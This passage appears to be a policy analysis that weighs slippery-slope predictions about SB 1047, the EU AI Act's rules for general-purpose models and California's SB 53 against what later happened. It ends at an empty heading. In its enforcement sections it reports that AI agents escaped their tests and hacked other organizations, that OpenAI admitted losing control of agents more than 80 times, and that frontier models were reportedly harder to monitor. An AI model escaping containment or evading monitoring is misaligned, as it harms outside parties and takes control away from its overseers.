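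Andreessen Horowitz's letter made a more careful case. The firm accepted that perjury requires willfulness, but noted that an executive would have to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of the harms a model might reasonably cause and to the risk that the company's precautions would fail. Because these are matters of judgment, an executive who left out a remote danger might fear that a prosecutor would later call the omission deliberate. Lawyers would then advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the statements less informative. Startups would feel the expense more than large companies with their own legal departments.

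That is a prediction about how cautious people would become, not a claim about what the law said, and it is believable because people do change their behavior to avoid small risks of prosecution. Brookings also reports a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the provision. But the legislature removed the penalty of perjury before the final vote. After that, no developer faced prison under the bill for what it filed, and claims to the contrary were out of date. A senior executive would still have had to sign the annual statement, with civil liability for lying in it.

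### Would companies have left California?

Critics warned that the bill would drive developers out of California. In February, Ball suggested they would move to Texas, writing "hello, Austin!" In June, Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that most startups would "simply have to relocate to more AI-friendly states or countries". In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) gave two reasons: the cost of working out whether the law applied and the fear of liability. Lofgren made the milder claim that there was a "real risk" companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California".

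Fortune (2024) reported in August that Wiener called the claim that developers would leave California a "tired argument". He said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its head office to Texas. It would have to give up its Californian customers, and few would abandon so large a market.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such rule. The firm was right about the text. No clause tied the bill's coverage to doing business in California or dealing with Californians, and the final version didn't add one. Courts also presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. Moving away would have let developers avoid the law if a court had accepted the firm's reading, but not if it had accepted Wiener's. The prediction that developers would leave therefore depended heavily on a legal question that the legislature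 had left open.

The firm also argued that the bill would violate the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. That argument weakens the prediction that developers would leave California, because they would have less reason to move if the law also burdened them in other states. A lawyer can still present the two as alternative arguments.

As evidence that companies do leave, the firm reported that California ranked ninth among the states for new tech businesses in 2023, and that San Francisco and San Jose had recently lost tech jobs. These figures predate the bill and cover the whole industry, so they are weak evidence of how AI developers would respond to safety testing. Europe offered better evidence. Apple and Meta had announced that they would hold back some AI products there, though neither had given up the European market as a whole. Andreessen Horowitz cited both companies, and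 Lofgren cited Meta. The two companies' decisions suggest that a developer unhappy with SB 1047 might have kept a model out of California rather than moved.

### Would regulators have expanded it?

Andreessen Horowitz made the fullest case that the bill would come to cover more models over time. The version then before the Assembly let the Frontier Model Division redefine covered models from 2027, and the firm saw "no guarantee that it will constrain its own authority". It also argued that technical progress would bring more models under the law even if officials did nothing. It cited the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", whose limits a modern smartphone would exceed, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year.

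Part of this rested on a misreading of the bill's compute thresholds. The firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, including Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. But that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The firm was counting compute from the models' original training, for which the threshold was 10^26. It also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the duties fell only on developers above the thresholds. The firm did have a point about fine-tuning, because the bill set a minimum amount of compute for it but no minimum cost. Legislators added the $10 million minimum later that month.

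The comparison with supercomputers fails because SB 1047 also set minimum training costs. The old export controls were based only on computing speed, so they covered more machines as chips improved. Under SB 1047, a model trained with 10^26 operations would have fallen outside the law once cheaper compute brought the cost of that training below $100 million. A state agency could have revised the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation. Even if the agency had lowered the main threshold to a single operation, the law would not have covered a new model trained with $90 million of compute.

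Midha objected that nobody knew whether the $100 million included researchers' salaries, data or earlier training runs. The final text counted only compute, though it was less clear about failed or preliminary runs. Rising budgets would still have brought more companies over the threshold, but these would have been companies able to spend $100 million on a single model, not the "budding coders" Li was worried about.

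Officials had more room to make the duties stricter than to extend them to new companies. The agency would have issued binding audit rules and yearly guidance on developers' other duties, subject to approval by a proposed oversight board. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim". The guidance would not have been binding, but developers would have had to consider it, and a court could have considered it when deciding whether a company had used reasonable care. The standard could realistically have risen this way without a new vote in the legislature. Chilson had described the same route from guidance to liability under the federal order.

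Some critics overstated how binding the guidance was. Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms to follow voluntary federal guidance that did not yet exist. The first version required developers to implement a wide range of guidance, but the final one required them only to consider it. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to a group of House Democrats who had made a similar claim, also pointed out that NIST had published guidance on managing the risks of foundation models in July 2024.

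Ball was more willing than most opponents to say that the bill had changed. When a reader listed the amendments under his February post, he agreed that the bill had improved "a great deal". According to Hyperdimensional, he still opposed it because of its unclear safety standards, unpredictable liability and Frontier Model Division. These objections don't depend on anyone being imprisoned or any model being banned, and they hold up better than his original ones.

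### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its thresholds. He wrote that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was making critical decisions, handling sensitive data or being used in a high-risk setting.

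In his veto message, Newsom mentioned the danger of curtailing innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he didn't say that the bill would ban open models, imprison anyone or drive companies away, or argue that a modest law would lead to a harsher one. If anything, his complaint about small models pointed toward a law with a wider reach. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing. Wiener called the veto a setback. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes his complaint that Newsom had criticized the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

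The veto left every forecast about the bill's effects untested. No developer had to decide whether to publish a covered model's weights under it, and no agency revised a threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce said afterwards that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). That claim cannot be checked, and neither can a supporter's assurance that the bill would have done no damage. If AI companies have stayed in California since, a critic can credit the veto. Only the claims about what the text required can be settled, and the critics' claims were mostly wrong about the final version, partly because the legislature had amended the bill in response to their objections.

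Newsom asked a group of experts to help design new guardrails and chose Li as one of its leaders. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill. The state enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law, a year later.

### Open models since the veto

Developers kept publishing open weights into 2026. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2 in 2019.

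None of the measures that American governments did adopt restricts the publication of open models, let alone imposes the ban that critics feared in 2024. SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a release, the AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, and Trump's order of June 2026 rules out licensing. However, the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a power to suspend a company's AI development, which could prevent a developer from publishing a model.

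## The EU's rules for general-purpose models: predictions and outcomes

The American measures of 2023 and 2024 ended or failed too early to show their effects, but the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Critics had predicted that the rules would shut out open models, drive American products from Europe and burden European developers with costs they couldn't bear. Most of these predictions were about the Act itself rather than a harsher law that might follow, which makes them easier to check.

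### The two tiers

The lower tier covers every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a page with the official text as it stood in July 2026, lists four main duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, its training and its tests, ready for the AI Office (the Commission's unit for supervising these models) to request;
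- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The compute threshold for this tier is low. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, roughly enough to train a model with a billion parameters. The guidelines allow exceptions for some models that meet these criteria and some that don't. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the changes.

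The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which means risk specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply.

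Those duties are to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. They don't require the Commission's approval before a release, but the Act lets the Commission intervene afterwards. A recital (an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law) lists restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model among the measures the Commission may request (SpringLex, 2024). From the start, the EU therefore combined a reporting duty with a power to halt models, without adopting licensing.

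Open-source providers get a partial exemption. They don't have to keep the technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and architecture and use a license that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The Commission's guidelines add that they may not charge for it. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, which is why *Open source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, calls the exclusion of open models "largely formal". The exemption doesn't apply in the upper tier, where an open model has the same duties as a closed one.

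### What critics predicted

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. National governments and then the European Parliament added them in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT made such models famous. A critic could call this a slippery slope, although it all happened within a single bill before it passed.

The earliest warnings concerned open models. In April 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes training data, wrote to the Parliament that rules requiring developers to monitor what others did with their models could make open release impossible in Europe. In May, a widely shared post on the blog Technomancers.ai went further, claiming that the Parliament's amendments would ban unlicensed generative models and make GitHub, the main website for sharing code, liable for hosting them.

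Altman made the best-known threat to withdraw on 24 May 2023, when he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

On 30 June more than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter against the version of the Act that the Parliament had adopted two weeks earlier. They objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of use, with disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They predicted that innovative companies would move abroad and investors would pull their money out of European models. The Parliament's text would have required every foundation model provider to assess its model's risks and register the model in an EU database. The final Act kept risk assessment only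 for the upper tier and dropped the registration, so the executives, like many critics of SB 1047, were objecting to a stricter text than the one that became law.

France, Germany and Italy nearly kept model rules out of the Act. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risks lay in applications and proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. France and Germany were home to the two most prominent European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also wanted lawmakers to regulate applications instead of models. The deal reached that December gave the three governments part of what they asked for. Following a code became the main way for developers to show compliance, but they could be fined for breaching their duties. A few days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would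 end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

The forecasts continued after the Act became law. *Innovation Can’t Win*, an article that the education company DeepLearning.AI published in late 2024, warned that such laws were making new models "legally risky and prohibitively expensive". On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, Mensch among them, asked for a two-year pause on both the rules for high-risk uses and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect a month later.

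Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice two weeks later, on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the Act. He predicted that this would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

### Who signed the Code

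Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported 26 first signatories on 1 August, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. By September 2026, the official list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories. It still included all the large developers, and it also included Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image models.

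Meta was on neither list. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. No Chinese company was on the first list, and the best-known Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, were still absent a year later.

Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. According to Euronews (2025), the Commission also said it would look harder at companies that didn't sign. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. The American government accused the Commission of forcing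 American companies to sign.

That accusation is too strong, since Meta and xAI declined and the law gave them another way to comply. But refusing the Code meant more work and a higher risk of investigation, so developers were under more pressure to sign than the word "voluntary" suggests. Kaplan's complaint that the Code went beyond the Act therefore has some merit, even if a developer can avoid the extra measures. His prediction that the Code would throttle frontier models fits the record less well, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accepted the safety chapter, which covers those models. It is unknown whether they would have offered more in Europe, or offered it sooner, without the Code.

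### Did companies withdraw their products?

Companies delayed or withheld AI products in Europe, and critics often cite these cases against the AI Act. In the clearest cases, however, the company or regulator gave another law as the reason.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the data protection authority | Data protection |
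| Google's Bard chatbot | Reached the EU in July 2023, after questions from the Irish regulator had delayed it | Data protection |
| Meta's AI assistant | Paused in June 2024, then launched with fewer functions in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Held back in 2024, then launched in spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | License withheld from people and companies based in the EU from September 2024 | Meta cited "unpredictable" regulation; the dispute was mainly over training on Europeans' data |

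The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest technology platforms. Apple argued that the law's interoperability requirement, under which rivals' products must work with Apple's, would compromise privacy and security. Apple also cited the law in September 2025 when it delayed a live translation feature for its earphones. By then the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for a month.

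Meta's Llama license is the critics' strongest example, because it covers a model, while the other entries in the table are finished products, and because Meta kept the EU exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025. *Innovation Can't Win* presents the decision as a consequence of tightening AI rules, but adds in the same passage that the image features might conflict with EU privacy law. When Meta first announced its plan in July 2024, the AI Act had not entered into force, and the company was in a dispute with European regulators over using Facebook and Instagram posts as training data. The Act may have added to Meta's caution, since a developer can plan for duties a year ahead, but nothing Meta said at the time indicated that it was the main reason.

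As predicted, European regulation kept some AI products from Europeans, mostly for months and in Llama's case for longer. But the prediction of withdrawal was wrong about which law would be responsible and about the scale. OpenAI, the company that had threatened to leave, signed the Code. Opponents of European technology regulation in general can fairly blame it for these delays, but the delays would probably have occurred even without the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

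The open letter also predicted that investors would abandon European developers. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the duties began to apply, in a round led by the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML. In 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models because, its founder said, the business case for a European language model was weak. Investors did not leave the sector as predicted, though one developer's success doesn't prove that the law was harmless to the others.

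### Open models under the Act

European developers kept publishing open weights after the duties took effect. Black Forest Labs published the weights of a new image model in November 2025, with limits on commercial use, and Mistral released Mistral Large 3 in December under a license that allows commercial use and modification. Mensch had asked for a pause in July 2025, but Mistral signed the Code within weeks. The company's conduct suggests that it disliked the rules but found them tolerable.

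LAION specifically feared a duty to monitor downstream use, but the final law contains no such duty for models in the lower tier. The claim about GitHub also proved wrong, because publishing a model requires no license and the duties fall on the company that places it on the market.

The fear remains reasonable for open models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must reduce systemic risks and track serious incidents even in copies they don't control. Since nobody can recall published weights, the Commission could effectively stop a dangerous open model only before publication or before many people had downloaded it. Its power to halt a model could therefore work more like a power to decide on release for open models than for closed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was above the threshold, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have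 until August 2027 to comply. No one has yet tested the rule on a case of this kind.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum fine for the largest developers is far above €15 million.

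The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler had found the office "very cooperative" until the requests went out. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. The other went to companies that had published no detailed training summary and had not joined the office's informal compliance talks.

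Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said about ten companies received the first set of requests and about twenty the second, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright requests alone is probably the total for both sets, since cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission confirmed that number for all the requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients.

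The first serious case followed the summer's break-ins, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and hacked other organizations. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, an official said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, and both handed over documents voluntarily. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, and describes the Commission as investigating the two companies.

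It isn't clear that the Act covers these events. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption applies to models under test. The Commission has a partial answer, because the duty to assess systemic risk extends to risks that arise from a model's development. But if the lawyers are right, the EU would need to amend the law to regulate testing, and supporters of the Act could cite the break-ins as a new reason to do so. Extending the rules from products to research would fit the slippery slope that critics describe, although the break-ins would explain the change better than the existence of the first law.

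In November the Commission was still asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, publishes the newsletter. The Commission reportedly also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In the same month several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell published an open letter urging EU leaders to go further where necessary, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted officials to verify developers' claims about themselves rather than rely on them.

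By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines against providers of general-purpose models and no restrictions or withdrawals of those models. It was still finishing the procedure for fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules from October that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Four months without a penalty are therefore weak evidence of how strict the office will be.

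The critics have been wrong about bans so far. The EU has not prohibited any general-purpose model, open or closed, and developers release models without asking permission first. But the Commission has had the power to take models off the market since the Act became enforceable, and officials can apply pressure without using it. Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission also sent developers guidance, along with its requests, on how outside evaluations should work. Neither the statement nor the guidance was an order, but developers who expect an inspection have good reason to pay attention to both.

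### The Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen and delay parts of the Act, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It is the strongest evidence in Europe against the idea that AI regulation can only tighten. The press release reproduced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* names two postponements:

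- the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027;
- the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The first group of duties was six days from taking effect when the Omnibus delayed it by sixteen months. In 2025 the Commission also withdrew a separate proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The withdrawal removed, at least in part, another burden that the 2023 letter had raised concerns about.

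The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed. The official text of Article 53 shows no amendment from the Omnibus, and the Commission began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026 as planned. The companies that asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 got most of what they wanted for high-risk uses but no delay for models. This is almost the reverse of what France, Germany and Italy argued for in 2023, which was a law that concentrated on applications and left models to codes of conduct.

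The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. A critic can point out that the list of banned practices grew within two years of the Act's entry into force, and that having a law already in place made it easier to add one. Lawmakers were responding to users of xAI's chatbot Grok, who had produced large numbers of sexualized images of real people around the start of 2026. The ban doesn't restrict models because of their size or capabilities, the kind of restriction opponents of frontier rules had feared.

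The Omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It loosened one part of the Act but extended a ban and the AI Office's authority. That record fits ordinary political bargaining better than a slide toward either looser or stricter regulation.

### How heavy was the burden?

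The forecast of disproportionate compliance costs is the hardest to judge, because developers have published little about what the rules cost them. The duties take real work to meet, and they apply to fairly small models. Mätzler says that the AI Office's first request was "not as simple as the title may suggest", and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. A company outside the EU also needs a representative before it can offer a closed model there.

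Some evidence suggests that the lower tier's requirements are manageable. The signatories include small developers, such as the French companies Pleias and LINAGORA. Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, argues in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that training summaries would reveal no trade secrets, since all large providers use more or less the same public data. This addresses an objection about confidentiality, but not the staff time a summary takes.

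But a year after the duty began to apply, about twenty companies had still not published an adequate summary, and the AI Office wrote to them. They may have found publishing one too costly, or too risky while authors and publishers were suing developers over training data, or they may have been waiting for enforcement to begin. The last explanation seems likely for at least some of them, because until August 2026 the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring the rule.

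The predicted burden is unproven for general-purpose models, and the stronger claim that costs would make development in Europe unworkable looks wrong. Critics have a better case on high-risk systems, where the EU decided that companies needed more time. The main test of the prediction will be the upper tier of general-purpose models, because developers' duties there grow with each incident they have to investigate, and the Commission has only just started to ask whether companies perform them.

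## California's SB 53: did transparency open the way to audits and liability?

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a second frontier AI bill by Scott Wiener, which mostly requires disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and notes that Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. A critic could take that as a warning that a state that starts by requiring disclosure may go on to require audits, and then hold developers liable for harm. Illinois required audits within ten months of SB 53's signing.

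### What SB 53 requires

The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those above its revenue threshold as well as its compute threshold. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's database defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The company chooses its own safeguards, but the state can penalize it for not following them. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

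Other information goes only to the government. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted both the reports and the summaries from public records requests.

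Employees who report dangers can sue a company that retaliates against them and recover their legal fees, as Latham & Watkins explains. A July 2025 draft also protected contractors, but late amendments narrowed who was covered, a change Winshell criticized in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Only the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the disclosure duties.

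### What the legislature left out

SB 53 contains none of SB 1047's duties to test models before release, hire auditors, be able to shut models down or hold back dangerous ones. It also drops SB 1047's link between penalties and harm. A developer that followed its own framework and reported honestly would owe nothing under SB 53 even if its model caused a disaster, and the victims would have to rely on ordinary law, as they did before.

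Wiener and his colleagues cut the bill down in stages. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, reports that he rebuilt SB 53 in July 2025 around the principle of "trust, but verify", which came from the report of a working group convened by Newsom. The San Francisco Public Press described an early version as "first and foremost a transparency bill, not a liability bill", but that version still required third-party audits. It would also have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation, as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that July. The final bill contained neither provision. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to the same kind of power to redefine in SB 1047.

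Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) blamed industry pressure for the loss of safety and liability provisions. The working group's report may have mattered as much. Tech Policy Press criticized the report for containing no substantive discussion of liability, and predicted that this omission would stall liability bills in California until at least 2026.

But the legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that additional legislation might then be necessary.

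### The foot in the door

The industry's response was much quieter than in 2024. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), and Anthropic endorsed it late in the session. OpenAI preferred federal rules and withheld its support until Newsom signed it. Meta called the bill a step toward balanced regulation. Most of the open criticism came from trade groups, and NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law* names the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association.

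Andreessen Horowitz came closest to a slippery-slope claim. After the signing, Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said the law included some thoughtful provisions for startups, but that its biggest danger was the precedent of states taking the lead in governing a national market. He feared fifty sets of rules that startups could not afford to follow. His prediction concerned the number of laws more than their severity, so the later audit requirement doesn't by itself confirm it. The broader claim that disclosure would lead to audits and liability is a natural extension of the case against SB 1047, but opponents of SB 53 seldom stated it so definitely.

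Some former critics of SB 1047 thought SB 53 was a reasonable place to stop. Zeff reported in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* (2025) that Dean Ball, who had accused the first version of SB 1047 of strangling AI, called SB 53 a victory for reasonable voices. Anthropic's Jack Clark praised it for setting transparency requirements "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". Edwards, in *California's newly signed AI law* (2025), saw the same restraint as a surrender to the technology companies. But if SB 53 was a stable compromise, legislators should have been content with it for some time.

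The law has not visibly deterred investors. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But half of that money was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the total is weak evidence about McCune's startups.

### From disclosure to audits

Four state laws followed SB 53.

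| Law | Signed | What it adds | Relation to SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Incident reports within 72 hours and a dedicated oversight office | Passed the legislature earlier, then moved closer to SB 53 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Partly modeled on SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| California's SB 813 | September 2026 | A voluntary system of independent verification | A separate bill, introduced before SB 53 became law |
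| California's AB 1405 | September 2026 | A registry of AI auditors, with standards for them | A separate bill, introduced before SB 53 became law |

New York's law does not fit the prediction that each law must be harsher than the last. The state legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the California law cannot have prompted it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 before she signed. California's compromise had given opponents of the stronger New York bill a respectable alternative. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the changes removed an audit requirement after months of talks in which the industry had heavy influence. The New York law also has no whistleblower provisions, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine,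 2026).

Illinois added an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes SB 315 as modeled "in significant part" on the two earlier laws, with similar duties to publish safety practices and report incidents. From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires the results to appear in a published report. It also requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins.

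The audit is less intrusive than a government safety test. Auditors check whether the company is keeping the promises in its own framework, and no official has to approve a model before release. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, still objected. Its representative told a committee in May that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The complaint is sensible, but it could lead to another law, because the obvious remedy is for a government to write the standards and certify the auditors.

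Two California laws from September 2026 set up part of a system for auditing AI. SB 813 establishes independent verification organizations to assess AI systems, under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the system as voluntary. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, technology trade associations opposed an earlier version that would have created a new state commission to write minimum and advanced standards. AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, so by then disclosure in California had led to a market for audits but not to an audit requirement.

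### Enforcement and liability

SB 53 had its first public controversy within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release (Fortune, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, thought the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law. There appears to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53.

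The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a larger gap. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. The statute counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. OpenAI disclosed the event anyway. On 21 August the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, becoming the first major lab to seek changes to SB 53, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

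Attorney General Rob Bonta took a different legal route, serving OpenAI with a subpoena on 1 October and suing the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

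Bonta brought his two claims under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53. He is asking for a court order changing OpenAI's practices, for the profits from its alleged misconduct, and for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK described them in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

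SB 53 did little to bring about the state lawsuits against AI companies, which look like the liability that critics feared. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT on 1 June 2026, though it is not among the three states with frontier transparency laws, so an attorney general evidently doesn't need such a law to sue an AI company. PPC Land (2026) reported that the complaint includes claims of negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Eight more states sued in October over harm to users.

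A transparency law could still help by requiring companies to publish safety promises, which the state can then compare with their conduct. Bonta's case depends on such a comparison. But OpenAI had been making public assurances about safety for years before SB 53 required a framework.

None of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois lets victims claim damages from a developer for harm its model causes. Their civil penalties are for breaches of the duties the laws impose. So far, the prediction that disclosure would lead to a liability statute has not come true in the states where that was most likely.

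### Did SB 53 make audits easier?

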